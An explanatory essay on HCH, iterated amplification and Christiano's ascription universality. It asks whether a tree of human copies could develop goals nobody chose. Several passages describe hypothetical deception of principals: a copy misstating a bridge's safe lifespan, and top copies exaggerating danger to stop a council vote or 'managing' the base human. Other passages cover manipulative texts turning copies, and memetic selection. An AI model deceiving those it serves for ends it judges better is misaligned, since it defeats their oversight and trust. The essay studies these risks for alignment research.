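# Universality and consequentialism in HCH: can a question-answering system built from many copies of a human avoid pursuing goals of its own?

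## What HCH is, and what it would mean for it to have goals

HCH is an idealised question-answering system in which copies of one person answer questions by consulting further copies of the same person. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, named it in January 2016, as a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he defined alignment as the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. Nobody could build HCH as described, because it requires perfect copies of a human being, possibly in enormous numbers. Researchers can still use it as a target by trying to train an AI system whose answers come close to HCH's. If HCH is trustworthy, that closeness gives some reason to trust the trained system too.

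In January 2019, Christiano raised the concern that a large enough tree of copied people, as in his own proposal, might come to contain reasoning that works towards a goal nobody in it chose. He also proposed a way for HCH to notice such reasoning and withhold its results. Whether well-meaning people could produce reasoning like this depends a good deal on how HCH works.

### How HCH answers a question

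Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a repost of the 2016 text, imagines that a man, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on down. Hugh is the base human, the person whom every node of the tree copies. With a limit on effort added, the procedure runs like this:

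1. A question Q arrives together with a budget n, which caps the total work HCH may spend on it.
2. The base human reads Q. If he can answer it unaided, he does. Otherwise he writes subquestions whose answers would help, and gives each one a share of the budget.
3. Each subquestion goes to a fresh copy of the base human, who sees only that subquestion and follows the same procedure.
4. The base human reads the answers that come back and writes an answer A to the original question.

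HCH is a family of systems. Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, pointed out that it has two settings, the choice of person and the time each copy has to think. He also noted that the scheme has to freeze time for each person while he waits for answers. Information moves only up and down the tree, and another commenter, Vaniver, noted that in a large mathematical proof, copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

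The budget ensures that the process stops. Vaniver observed that if Hugh always passed his question on unchanged, the result would be an infinite chain that never did any work. Christiano agreed that unless the chain ends somewhere, several different systems could satisfy his definition, even for a known human. The commenter cousin_it suggested one in which every copy gives a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. When every subquestion carries a smaller budget than the question above it, the chain has to end, and the answers at the bottom then determine all the answers above.

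Suppose a town council asks HCH about an old road bridge and allows a budget of ten units, where one unit pays for one person's thinking. The base human keeps one unit and splits the other nine evenly among three subquestions. His part of the record might look like this:

| Entry | Text | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Should the town repair the bridge or replace it, and when? | 10 |
| Q₁ | What would each option cost over thirty years? | 3 |
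| A₁ | Repair would cost 6 million, replacement 5 million. | |
| Q₂ | How long will the bridge stay safe with no work at all? | 3 |
| A₂ | About four years. | |
| Q₃ | What would happen to people who cross it if it closed for a year? | 3 |
| A₃ | Most would drive twenty minutes further. Ambulances would too. | |
| A | Replace it, but put up a temporary crossing first. There is time. | |

Each of the three copies has enough budget to think and to ask two more copies a smaller question each. Those six copies have one unit each and cannot ask anyone. The tree has ten people in all. Its transcript is the record of the questions and answers at every level, in this case ten of each. The table shows the four question-answer pairs that the person at the top saw.

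The final answer adds a judgement that none of the subanswers contained, that slower ambulances matter more than a quick start. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) make the general point that a good answer is defined only by the process itself. The standard is implicit in how a person combines the subanswers, and combining them usually takes value judgements as well as facts.

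The commenter cousin_it asked Christiano what a large tree could achieve, with ten levels, ten subquestions per person and one day of thinking for each person. Counting the person at the top as the first level, that tree has 1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 nodes. Together they do about three million years of human thinking, though nine-tenths of them are at the bottom with no one to consult. Christiano estimated that the tree's reach was "in the ballpark of" going from no calculus to general relativity, but he said that this would depend on the human and was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic. He also had in mind a somewhat stronger version of HCH with pointers, which let one person pass on a body of material without reading it.

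cousin_it was among the less optimistic, since a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. The objection is a serious one. No one in the tree ever gets a second day, so any understanding that takes longer than a day to acquire would have to exist in the messages that pass between people, without any one of them having it.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is the training scheme that connects HCH to real AI systems. It aims to supply a training signal for tasks too large for one person to perform or judge, such as designing a transit system. In the amplification step, a human splits a question into subquestions and puts them to copies of the current AI model, whereas in HCH he would put them to copies of himself. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the human H working with several copies of the model X. In the distillation step, X trains on this team's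 questions and answers until it can predict the answers on its own. The two steps then repeat with the improved model. X starts out answering at random, so at first the human can give useful answers only to questions he can handle alone. Once X has learned to answer those, it can help him with slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and X learned almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers. A hand-written program split up the questions in these trials, so, as they acknowledge, the trials did not test whether people can split up interesting real-world questions.

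If distillation worked perfectly, X would end up answering as a human would with X's help, which is the definition of HCH. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes HCH as the fixed point of the amplification step, meaning a system that the step leaves unchanged. Reaching it would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time. Training can miss its target. A researcher who posts as capybaralet has argued that slight errors in imitating a person's planning could produce a planner with dangerous long-term aims, an argument Rohin Shah summarised in his Alignment Newsletter. Better training might fix such errors, but it would not fix a flaw in HCH itself, because HCH is the training target and a more accurate model would reproduce the flaw more accurately.

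### What counts as a goal

In this literature, a consequentialist is a process that chooses its outputs for their predicted effects on some outcome. The term does not refer to the ethical theory of the same name. A chess program is a familiar example, since it picks moves based on the positions it predicts will follow. Hubinger contrasts such processes with a model that picks its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, regardless of the output's effects.

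We can tell the two apart in the bridge example, where one copy reported that the bridge would stay safe for about four years. If that figure rests only on evidence about the steel, it would be the same whatever the council meant to do with it. If the copy believed the true figure was six but wrote four because he expected the council to put off the work if he wrote six, he was using his answer as a means to an end. That end need not be malicious. Hubinger gives the example of a model that simplifies its answers, making them less useful, so that the human who consults it becomes easier to predict.

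An observer might say that HCH "has goals" in three different situations. The most innocent is when HCH plans on request. If the council asked how to open a new crossing before winter, the copies would draw up a plan and choose each step for its effects. HCH would be reasoning about how to reach a goal, but the council supplied that goal and can drop it by asking something else. People want a system like HCH largely for this sort of work.

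The copies might also act on the base human's own values. Suppose he loves the river under the bridge and would rather nothing were built there. Every person in the tree is the same man, so each copy may bias his estimates in the river's favour without conspiring, and no one with different values is there to object. Hubinger allows for this when he writes that HCH's alignment is likely to depend heavily on the specific humans and the policy they follow, and that they might carry out a misaligned policy by accident or on purpose. But the goal belongs to a known person, whom someone selected and can question, instruct or replace. If the person asking the question is also the base human, most of the worry goes away.

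Christiano's 2019 post concerned a stranger possibility, in which reasoning inside the tree works towards an outcome that neither the asker nor the base human wants. This is called malicious computation, though nobody in the tree needs to feel malice. Shah, who summarised the post in a later issue of the Alignment Newsletter, describes it as running "on top of" the people, something like the way a program runs on a processor whose circuits carry out each instruction without sharing the program's purpose. Christiano's guess about general relativity already assumes something similar, that an understanding of calculus can exist in the messages between people without existing in any of them. If so, perhaps an aim can too. Shah mentions memetic selection as a source, in which the messages most likely to be repeated come to dominate, and he imagines it at work among 10¹⁰⁰ humans. With ten subquestions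 per person, a tree would need about a hundred levels to reach that size.

Malicious computation is the main problem here, and the base human's values are a related worry. The two could look alike from outside, since in both cases the council gets advice biased towards an end it did not choose. A council that distrusts the base human can pick someone else, but there is no obvious reason why a different, equally well-meaning person would stop malicious computation, which never depended on anyone's wishes. It is hard to judge how likely malicious computation is. Shah wrote that he did not understand the post very well and would have liked a more concrete example of how malicious optimisation could arise on top of the people. His request is fair, because nobody can run HCH to check, so the case for worry has to rest on argument.

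### Why helpful people might not make a helpful tree

The hope is that if every person in the tree tries to help, the tree as a whole will help too. Hubinger reasons that HCH consists entirely of humans and its designers can control what those humans do, so the designers should be able to ensure that all the optimisation comes from the humans. This looks like a proof by induction. The people at the bottom consult nobody, and by assumption they try to help. A person one level up also tries to help, and relies only on answers from people who were trying to help. The same holds at every level above.

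The problem arises between levels, because each person passes only an answer up the tree, not the good intentions behind it. That person may never have seen the question two levels above that the answer will help to settle. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the example of an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants proposes increasing the number of views. A second group, which doesn't know how views relate to revenue, competently pursues that subgoal by counting every view three times. Each group responded to the request it was given, but together they optimised for something of no use to the operator.

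Such errors get worse as the layers of delegation increase. The same *FAQ* acknowledges that when one well-meaning assistant delegates to another through a hundred layers, the last will by default have an extremely distorted version of what the first person cared about. Intentions can't be measured in percentages, but as a rough illustration, if each handover preserved 99 per cent of the original purpose, about 90 per cent would remain after ten handovers and 37 per cent after a hundred.

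A tree can also go wrong without gradual distortion. The *FAQ* raises the possibility of a "weirdly compelling argument" that makes a group of aligned agents behave unpredictably or work against the operator's wishes. In an ordinary committee, such an argument might persuade one member but not the others. HCH consists of copies of the same person, so an argument that persuades one copy may persuade any copy that encounters it. Christiano doubts that keeping strange material away from each copy would be enough. In *Towards formalizing universality* he writes that a team may still behave badly in "exotic corners of the input space" even if each member is sheltered from exotic inputs. The team as a whole can encounter a combination that no single member sees.

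Christiano responds to the problem of distortion by asking that every agent in such a scheme not only want to help but also be extremely cautious about whether it is helping, and check with its overseer when it is unsure. He calls this property corrigibility. He expects it to reinforce itself, because an agent that worries about its own mistakes will look for more ways it could be mistaken. An assistant of this kind would probably have caught the YouTube error by asking what the views were for. In HCH, a copy cannot ask the person above him such a question while he works, but he can send back an answer that says the original question is unclear. The support for these claims is thin so far. The *FAQ* describes the claim that corrigibility is robust as one of Christiano's strong intuitions, and says he would be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda if it proved wrong. It leaves open how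 to make aligned agents more capable without introducing misaligned behaviour.

Each person sees only a small part of the tree, which also limits what caution can do. The man at the top of the bridge tree read one question and three answers. In the tree of ten levels, nobody reads more than one question and ten answers out of more than a billion of each. A malicious computation spread across thousands of exchanges could look ordinary to every careful person who handled a piece of it. To catch it, the system would need some way to access all the knowledge in the computation as a whole, which is roughly the property Christiano calls universality.

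## How goals could arise in a tree of well-meaning humans

A tree of well-meaning people could still produce answers that serve a goal nobody asked for. The goal might come from what they repeat to one another, or from something one of them reads. It might also come from the base human, if the tree gives him so much power that he begins to think misleading people is worthwhile.

### Messages that people feel they must repeat

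In a tree with ten subquestions per person, each person reads ten answers and writes one, leaving out most of what they read. The person above them then leaves out most of what remains. A statement usually survives because it is true and relevant, but it could also survive because it is alarming or unusually well put. Memetic selection works through these choices. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah compares it with the evolution of humans and says that selection among 10¹⁰⁰ people should be much stronger. Evolution produced animals with goals despite having none itself, and the worry is that memetic selection could do the same in the tree.

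In one example from online discussion of HCH, a copy far down the tree ignores his question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. In the bridge tree, the man estimating extra driving times might come across a claim that a dam upstream is unsafe. He drops his question and writes that the council must hear about the dam at once, adding a short argument. The man above him wanted only driving times, but he is conscientious and thinks leaving out a real warning is much worse than repeating a false one, so he passes it on in slightly clearer words. The next man up sees a clear warning that a careful colleague thought worth repeating. By the time the warning reaches the top, several people appear to have endorsed it, though none of them has checked it.

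Nobody in this story lies, and the dam may really be unsafe. The danger is that each man's decision depends partly on how urgent the message sounds. A less obvious habit has the same effect: people tend to leave out evidence against their conclusions without meaning to deceive anyone. The answer reads better without its weak points, so the person above is more likely to rely on it.

A toy model gives a sense of how much this depends on the readers. It is only an illustration and does not come from Christiano or Shah. Let each person ask b subquestions, and let the tree go d levels down from the top, so that there are bᵈ people at the bottom. Each of them starts an urgent message with chance q, and each person above repeats a message he receives with chance p. A message needs d people in a row to repeat it before it appears in the final answer, so the expected number of arrivals is

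q × bᵈ × pᵈ = q(bp)ᵈ.

If b = 10, d = 10 and q is one in a million, the ten billion people at the bottom start about ten thousand messages. If each reader repeats a message with chance 0.3, about six messages in a million survive ten readers, so on average 0.06 messages reach the top. If the chance is 0.5, about one in a thousand survives, and about ten reach the top.

| Chance p of repeating the message | Expected arrivals with 10 levels | Expected arrivals with 20 levels |
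|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻¹² |
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | about 3,500 |
| 0.5 | about 10 | about 95 million |

These figures count every chain of repetition separately, but the man at the top reads only ten answers, and one sentence in his reply could be the end of thousands of chains. Suppose instead that each man repeats the warning at most once, and that each time he receives it there is an independent chance p that he decides to repeat it. The final answer then has about a 6 per cent chance of containing the warning when p is 0.3, and over a 99 per cent chance when p is 0.5.

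The product bp matters most. It is like the reproduction number of an infectious disease, the average number of people each patient infects. Extra levels make the tree safer if bp is below one, but if it is above one, any tree becomes unsafe once it is deep enough. When p is 0.3, three more levels would be enough to bring the expected number of arrivals above one. When p is 0.5, making people at the bottom a thousand times less likely to start such messages only compensates for about four extra levels. Making readers less likely to repeat the messages helps much more, but with ten subquestions per person, they would have to repeat fewer than one in ten to keep bp below one.

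A sensible base human might easily keep p low by making it a rule to ignore any answer that strays from his question, which would stop crude warnings about dams. But p varies from message to message, so a low average can be misleading. Suppose 999 in every thousand of these messages persuade nobody and that readers, all being the same man, repeat the remaining one nine times in ten. The average p is then below one in a thousand, yet about ten of the ten thousand messages at the bottom are persuasive, and three or four of them can be expected to reach the top. Small advantages also compound. If readers repeat an alarming message with chance 0.5 and a dull correction with chance 0.3, the ratio of alarming messages to corrections grows about 165-fold over ten levels.

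### How far real organisations are a guide

Some critics of HCH cite companies and governments, which often do a bad job of passing information up through many layers, as evidence against it, but the people in a company want different things. A manager may exaggerate to protect his budget or take credit for a colleague's idea, and economists' explanations of inefficiency generally depend on such conflicts of interest. Copies of one person have no careers to protect, and in the idealised version they also cost nothing, so HCH could devote most of its effort to checking and coordination, which no company could afford.

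The critics answer that well-meaning people can still struggle to judge and share information. At start-ups of around twenty employees, nearly everyone shares the same aim, yet people still find it hard to work out which contributions mattered and who needs to know what. A man in HCH has the same difficulty when he reads ten answers on subjects he has not studied. If he cannot tell which answer has the best evidence, he will judge them partly by how well they read. HCH therefore still selects for persuasive answers, even though a shared purpose stops people from distorting them deliberately.

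Large societies also pass on an enormous number of messages, and memetic selection has not brought them to a halt. One likely reason is that people notice when false beliefs lead to failures, such as a bridge falling down because it was built on a false theory. A tree of people who only think and write can check messages only against what they already know. If the copies could run experiments on many of their subquestions, false messages would spread less easily, at least on matters that experiments can settle, though this would help much less with questions of value.

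Messages must also survive rewording, because each person writes their own answer. A strange string of characters that hypnotised its readers would not last long, since a single paraphrase would destroy it. The messages most likely to last are those that people restore when they are slightly garbled, such as a particular way of framing a problem, a mood of gloom, or a conspiracy theory whose gaps each reader fills in. These look like exaggerated forms of ordinary human thinking. The answer at the top would likely be worse and biased towards the base human's own weaknesses, but that bias need not amount to a plan.

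### A question or answer that turns someone against his task

A copy could also change suddenly because of something he reads. Some readers of political and religious texts have given up their earlier aims, adopted new ones and felt a duty to convert others. A carefully chosen base human who is at work and on his guard would be much harder to sway than most people, but he would also encounter stranger material than they do.

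Suppose that one copy uses an automated theorem prover to look for unforeseen consequences of his assumptions. The prover returns a proof that someone will simulate him many times and torture every simulation unless he acts in a certain way, and he cannot find a mistake in it. He might be brave enough to refuse, but he would comply if he were frightened, and an intelligent, level-headed person might be frightened precisely because he understood the proof. It is some comfort that nobody is known to have met a convincing argument like this, but people have explored only a small part of what could be written down, and nobody designed the human mind to be secure against all of it.

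A copy seems unlikely to meet such a text by accident. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 280 characters made only of letters and spaces, and nearly all of them are nonsense. Even a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people, each reading one string, would see only about one in 10³⁰⁰ of them. Reading strings at random would therefore turn up a dangerous one only if such strings were fairly common. People in the tree instead read what other people write, most of which resembles what humans have read safely for centuries, so accidents should be rarer still.

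Deliberate search is much more dangerous than chance. Someone who picks up books at random in a library is less likely to lose his convictions than someone whose books are chosen by a skilled recruiter. The search could happen outside the tree. A hostile person with a powerful AI system could look for a question that seems harmless to whoever submits it but leads the copies, several levels down, to write something that makes one of them adopt different goals. The search could also happen inside the tree, if a copy runs a program he does not understand.

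Once a copy has turned, his message doesn't have to be naturally catchy, because he can write his answer to influence the man above him. He knows that man better than any outside manipulator could, because he was the same man until he read the text. He can also put the text into his own subquestions to recruit the people below him. But he sees only one subquestion and may have little idea what the whole tree is for, and his parent has nine other answers to compare with his. He will do best if he can pass the text itself upwards so that his parent turns too. Limiting messages to a shorter length would make that harder, but it would also restrict what the honest copies could explain to one another.

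In this case the tree does contain something with a goal. The turned copy chooses his words for their predicted effects, and he works towards an outcome that the base human would have rejected before reading the text. This doesn't require a long process of selection. It does require that a text with this power exists and that someone in the tree comes across it, and both are uncertain.

### A good person with a great deal of power

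A person who would not mislead us in ordinary life might do so if he had copies to help him, although the assumption that he wouldn't is a common reason for trusting HCH. What it makes sense to do for the sake of a value depends on the means available. If a friend had a trillion dollars, his values might stay exactly the same, but his plans would change.

In an extreme case, the base human knows that writing "42" will save the world and writing anything else will destroy it. Someone asks him for the capital of France. He writes "42", as most decent people would, and a faithful copy of him does the same. HCH reliably answers the question it is asked only as long as the base human thinks answering it is the best use of his reply.

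Suppose the town council asks about its bridge, and while working on the answer the tree discovers that the council is about to approve a chemical plant above the town's water supply. The vote is tomorrow, and it would take weeks to persuade the councillors with an honest explanation. If the answer exaggerated the danger of the bridge, the council would cancel the vote to deal with the emergency. In ordinary life the base human would write a worried letter and accept that it might fail. With the tree's help, he is far more confident in his judgment of the plant and has a much better idea of which exaggeration would work.

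Every copy who learns the same facts will tend to reach the same conclusion, so this can happen without anything spreading through the tree. The decision would most likely come from near the top, where a copy knows who asked the question and roughly what his answer will do. A copy several levels down who is counting ambulances knows nothing about the vote, so he has no reason to bias his count.

Strictly speaking, this is not malicious computation, because the base human approves of the outcome, but that may not reassure the council much. The problem remains even when the base human asks the question himself. By the time they answer, the copies at the top have read things that he has not. They might decide that he would resist the truth if they simply told him, and that he would later thank them for managing him.

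Supporters of HCH can reply that they want only a modest assistant that works on the question it receives, even a foolish one. They could choose someone with that temperament and tell him to stick to the question. But the argument for trusting HCH depends on its doing what the human would do, and in these cases the human would not stick to the question. A rule against irrelevant answers would block "42", but the man would still want to get the number out and would look for a permitted way. Choosing the right person does help here, more than it does against memetic selection. Someone who avoids deception because it often has bad results could be led to deceive whenever the results look good. Someone who regards honesty as a duty in itself would need a much stronger reason to give it up, though in an extreme case he might still have one.

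### From spreading to pursuing a goal

A message can spread without pursuing a goal, as a catchy tune does. In the toy model, the message never changes, and nobody chooses it for its effect on the council. If the council lost interest in dams, the same warning would still arrive, whereas a consequentialist would switch to something else that influenced the council.

*What failure looks like*, an essay on how an AI catastrophe might unfold, makes a similar argument from selection to goals for machine-learning systems. It claims that training, like competitive economies or natural ecosystems, can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence and may end up dominating a system's behaviour. An equivalent in HCH might begin with a warning that comes with advice on how to present it, such as showing a doubtful reader the engineering report, giving a busy one the single alarming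 figure, and asking the people below for more supporting evidence. Readers might find this advice helpful and follow it. A warning with such advice would reach the top more often than a plain one, and the advice already resembles a simple strategy. Several rounds of improvement could make it a better strategy without anyone planning it.

When people in HCH ask all their subquestions at once, there is little room for improvement through selection, because each level of the tree provides only one round. A tree ten levels deep has ten rounds, and Shah's tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people has about a hundred. Human ancestors, by comparison, have gone through hundreds of thousands of generations since they separated from the ancestors of chimpanzees. Each round also supplies little information. Choosing one answer out of ten supplies log₂10, or about 3.3 bits, so a hundred levels supply about 330 bits, enough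 to specify about forty characters of text at eight bits each. These estimates make Shah's claim that selection in the tree would be much stronger than evolution look doubtful. They are rough, however, and they ignore the important fact that people rewrite messages intelligently, whereas mutations are random. One round in HCH could therefore achieve more than one generation does in nature.

If each person asks subquestions one after another and uses earlier answers to write later questions, a message can come up from one branch, go down into the next, and come back up in a revised form. The same can happen below every person in the tree. With ten subquestions each and ten levels below the top, a message could in principle pass through more than ten billion people in sequence, compared with only a few in the earlier arrangement. Most of those people would probably drop the message or return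 to their own work. But the argument that HCH allows too few rounds for goals to develop depends on people not asking questions this way, and designers might well have them do so to make the tree more capable.

Calling the same copy repeatedly would add a different pressure if copies remembered earlier conversations. People would return to the copies whose answers had seemed most useful and stop consulting the rest, so habits that kept people coming back would become more common, regardless of what anyone intended. A copy with a memory could also learn from the next question whether his last answer had the effect he hoped for. In the basic version, he never finds out what happened to his answer, which makes it hard for him, or for any pattern that works through him, to become skilled at influencing people.

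Shah complained that he lacked a concrete example of malicious optimisation on top of HCH, and wanted to see how it could happen even when the people receive only a small set of inputs on which they are "secure". Part of the answer is that the copies could carry out a chess program by hand. Each would only compare two numbers or copy a symbol, and none would need to know that a game was in progress. In principle, enough people who follow simple rules and keep notes can run any computer program, so optimisation can exist on top of people even when every message they read is harmless on its own.

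The chess example does not explain where a malicious program would come from. A turned copy could write one, or someone could copy one from an outside source without understanding it. For memetic selection to build one, a long series of partly finished versions would each have to be worth repeating, and people would have to assemble the pieces without noticing what the pieces did. Memetic selection looks too weak to do this, at least in a single pass through the tree. Misalignment from a turned copy or an overconfident base human requires fewer unlikely steps, because a capable mind with a goal is already present.

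### Rare failures and dangerous inputs

In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah distinguishes two assumptions about how failures happen. Under the easier assumption, any HCH computation with budget n has a small chance ε of becoming malicious, regardless of the question or what happened in earlier calls. Under the harder one, particular inputs make failure very likely.

If one bad copy can spoil the final answer, a small chance of failure in each copy matters more in a larger tree. If each copy independently has a chance ε of going wrong, the chance that at least one of N copies does so is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ten copies and a failure rate of one per cent, that chance is nearly ten per cent. For a tree of just over a billion copies to be fairly safe, ε would have to be well below one in a billion.

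Perfect copies who start in exactly the same state and read the same words should do the same thing, so copies would fail at random only if there were small differences between them. Copies produced by an AI model trained to imitate the base human could easily differ in this way, for instance because the model samples its answers. Even then, the chance of failure would probably not be the same for every question, since some questions are surely more dangerous than others. Assuming that each copy fails at random with the same probability is useful mainly because it keeps the calculations simple.

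The two assumptions can look identical in a test. Suppose one tree fails one time in a hundred on every question, and another always fails on one question in a hundred. A tester who asks each tree a thousand random questions will see about ten failures from both. If he asks the failed questions again, the first tree will usually get them right, while the second will fail every time. An attacker who knows which questions the second tree fails on can make it fail whenever he likes, but he can't do this to the first.

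The warning about the dam involves both sorts of failure. It starts as a rare accident at the bottom of the tree, but once someone writes it down, it becomes an input, and wording that persuades one copy will probably persuade the next. The frightening proof and the vote on the chemical plant are almost entirely cases of dangerous inputs, so running HCH again would probably give the same result. Using more copies of the same man as checkers does not automatically solve this, because a checker may have to read the dangerous text to judge it.

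## Universality: knowing whatever another computation knows

A malicious computation that no single person in HCH could spot would still usually need information to succeed, such as which wording will get a false warning past a sceptical reader. If HCH could learn everything the computation as a whole had worked out, it would also learn why that wording would work. Christiano calls a system universal if it can do this for every computation up to some size. *Towards formalizing universality* gives memetic selection as one reason for making the definition so broad. A large enough group of people might produce patterns that an observer could describe as having beliefs, and Christiano wants a universal system to know everything those patterns know.

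The property's full name is ascription universality. Christiano deliberately chose an awkward name, partly to mark the definition as preliminary and partly to keep the simpler word free for a better definition.

### Reading beliefs off a computation

Christiano calls the question-answering system that people consult A and the computation they are worried about C. People find out what A believes by asking it. If someone asks A whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and A answers "probably", then A believes that there probably are. This test could get a person's beliefs wrong if they were lying or spoke only Spanish, but it suits A because the people who use A can't act on a fact that it contains but doesn't report.

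Asking C what it believes would not work, because C may produce no English, or may produce English meant to mislead. Christiano therefore allows many ascription procedures, which are reasonable ways of attributing beliefs to a computation. For example, an observer could assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out what it would have to believe for its moves to make sense. After enough games, she might conclude that it believes a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is a turn gained in bringing out one's pieces). She could also assume that the program is trying to look like a human player, and work out what it believes about humans. Christiano does not choose between these readings, so a universal system has to do at least as well as the beliefs that either one yields.

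Another way to infer what a computation knows is to examine how its behaviour depends on the facts. Suppose a program outputs 1 when given the number 113327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite (a product of smaller whole numbers). The observer can then conclude that the program knows 113327 is prime. But 113327 could not have been composite, since arithmetic does not vary. Christiano says he does not know whether anyone can make this kind of "would have been" precise.

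An observer may also apply these procedures to part of a computation, or to a computation under particular conditions. If a program gives different answers in Spanish and English, she can ascribe a separate set of beliefs to it for each language. This is important for HCH because the suspicious pattern is unlikely to coincide with one person or one branch. She may ascribe different beliefs to the man who rewords a warning about a dam than to the pattern of messages that includes his sentence.

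The procedure must not supply the knowledge itself. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah gives the example of a program that answers "Yes" to everything. It answers "Yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but nobody should credit it with settling a problem that took mathematicians more than three centuries. Similarly, a sufficiently elaborate codebook could translate the random contents of a computer's memory into tomorrow's newspaper, but all the knowledge would be in the codebook.

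At the other extreme, a reader of Christiano's post asked whether a program that converts images from GIF to JPEG believes that one format is better. Christiano replied that he does not assume there is a fact of the matter about what any system believes. He would even let an observer say that an adding program has fixed views about which operations please God. Such arbitrary beliefs don't harm the definition, because they give nobody a reason to trust the program, so A can easily match them. A computation is hard to match only when it does work that makes its beliefs accurate.

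### When one set of beliefs dominates another

A can be better informed than C without being more accurate on every question. No system could meet that standard, because even true information makes some beliefs less accurate. Suppose someone rolls a fair die and gets a two. A person who knows nothing about the roll gives each number a probability of 1/6. A second person has learned, correctly, that the number is even, so she gives 1/3 each to two, four and six. She is better informed, but her probability for four has moved from 1/6 to 1/3, further from the truth.

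Lucky guesses cause a similar problem. Shah imagines two programs, one that believes P = NP and another that believes P ≠ NP. P = NP would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and nobody has settled whether it is true. One of the two programs must be right, so a system could match both on accuracy only by solving the problem. But neither program has a good reason for its belief, and it would be strange to call a system ignorant for failing to match a lucky guess.

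Christiano would have liked to compare justified beliefs, but he knew of no adequate definition of justification. He therefore asks which beliefs a particular observer would trust. Let E[X] be the observer's expectation of some quantity X. If X is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not, then E[X] is the probability she gives to the event. Let E₁ and E₂ be two other sets of expectations, such as A's and C's. Then E₁ epistemically dominates E₂, for this observer, if

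E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. The property Φ stands for anything the observer might learn about the two sets of beliefs. On the left is what she expects X to be once she has learned it. On the right is what she expects E₁'s estimate of X to be. If the two are always equal, she goes by E₁ no matter what she hears about E₂.

The bridge shows how this works in numbers. Let X be 1 if the bridge fails within four years. Suppose the observer is a councillor who knows the record of fifty similar bridges, all of which looked sound in photographs (the figures are invented):

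| Result of an ultrasound scan | Bridges | Failed within four years | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| No crack | 40 | 1 | 0.025 |
| All fifty | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |

E₂ comes from a program that has only the photograph of the council's bridge, so it gives X a value of 0.2. E₁ comes from a program that has the same photograph and a scan showing a crack, so it gives 0.9. A councillor who learns both figures should expect 0.9, as the formula requires, rather than the average of 0.55. The scan program has already taken the photograph into account, and nine of the ten bridges with a clean photograph and a crack failed.

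The photograph program does not dominate the scan program, although its estimate is reasonable. If the councillor heard only its figure of 0.2, she would accept it, because a fifth of the bridges that looked sound failed. Once she learned that the scan program gave 0.9, she would abandon 0.2. Dominance has to hold for every Φ because otherwise a merely reasonable estimate would pass the test. E₁ must already include everything useful in E₂, so that hearing about E₂ never gives the observer a reason to depart from E₁.

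A property is "nice", roughly, if it is simple to define and can be established from a finite number of estimates, each known to limited precision. "E₁ gives X a value between 0.89 and 0.91" is nice, but "E₁ gives X exactly 0.9" is not. The restriction is there because some quantities depend on the beliefs themselves. For example, let X be 1 if E₁ gives X a value below one half, and 0 otherwise. If E₁ gives 0.3, then X is 1, and if E₁ gives 0.7, then X is 0, so either estimate makes itself wrong. Christiano thinks this is the weakest restriction that could plausibly prevent such paradoxes. He is not sure that the formula is exactly right, but he thinks it is at least roughly what he wants.

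Dominance also depends on where the numbers come from. Suppose one program calculates the chance of failure from the scan, another has 0.9 written into its code, and their outputs happen to be identical. The councillor could reasonably trust the first and ignore the second. The definition treats Shah's two programs the same way. One of them is right about P and NP, but an observer with no reason to think so would not change her mind on learning its belief.

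### What the observer knows and the system does not

The formula requires the observer to trust E₁ over both E₂ and her own earlier opinion. If Φ is only the fact that E₁ gives X about 0.9, she must now expect about 0.9, whatever she thought before. In reply to a reader's question, Shah said that this applies to every observer, not only those whose beliefs come from a computation of the sort that A covers. However, Φ may describe only E₁ and E₂, so if the councillor learned what a third program believed about the bridge, she could disagree with E₁.

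Such complete trust is easy to lose. Suppose engineers had reinforced the one cracked bridge, out of ten, that stood. The councillor knows that a crew has just reinforced the council's bridge in the same way, but the scan program has no record of the work. She expects X to be 0 and the program's estimate to be 0.9. The two sides of the formula differ, so for her the scan program does not dominate anything, not even the program that has only a photograph.

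More intelligence would not necessarily help. One commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that X might be a random number that the observer had just thought up, which no amount of reasoning would reveal to anyone else. The commenter suggested a weaker condition:

E[X | E₁[X]] = E[X | E₁[X], Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Here the observer may combine E₁'s estimate with what she already knows. The only requirement is that learning more about E₁ and E₂ should not change her own estimate of X once she has heard E₁'s. The reinforced bridge meets this requirement because the councillor expects X to be 0 both before and after she learns more.

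Christiano answered with a more complicated case, which two bridges can illustrate. The scan program knows that the north bridge will fail and the south bridge will not, but not which one the council is asking about. It therefore gives a probability of 0.5 that the bridge in question will fail. The councillor knows that the council means the north bridge, but not which bridge is unsound. When she hears 0.5, she also expects 0.5. If she then learns that the program is certain the north bridge will fail, her expectation rises to 1. The extra information changes her mind, so the weaker condition fails too. The program still needs to know what she knows, because their knowledge could combine into an answer that neither had alone.

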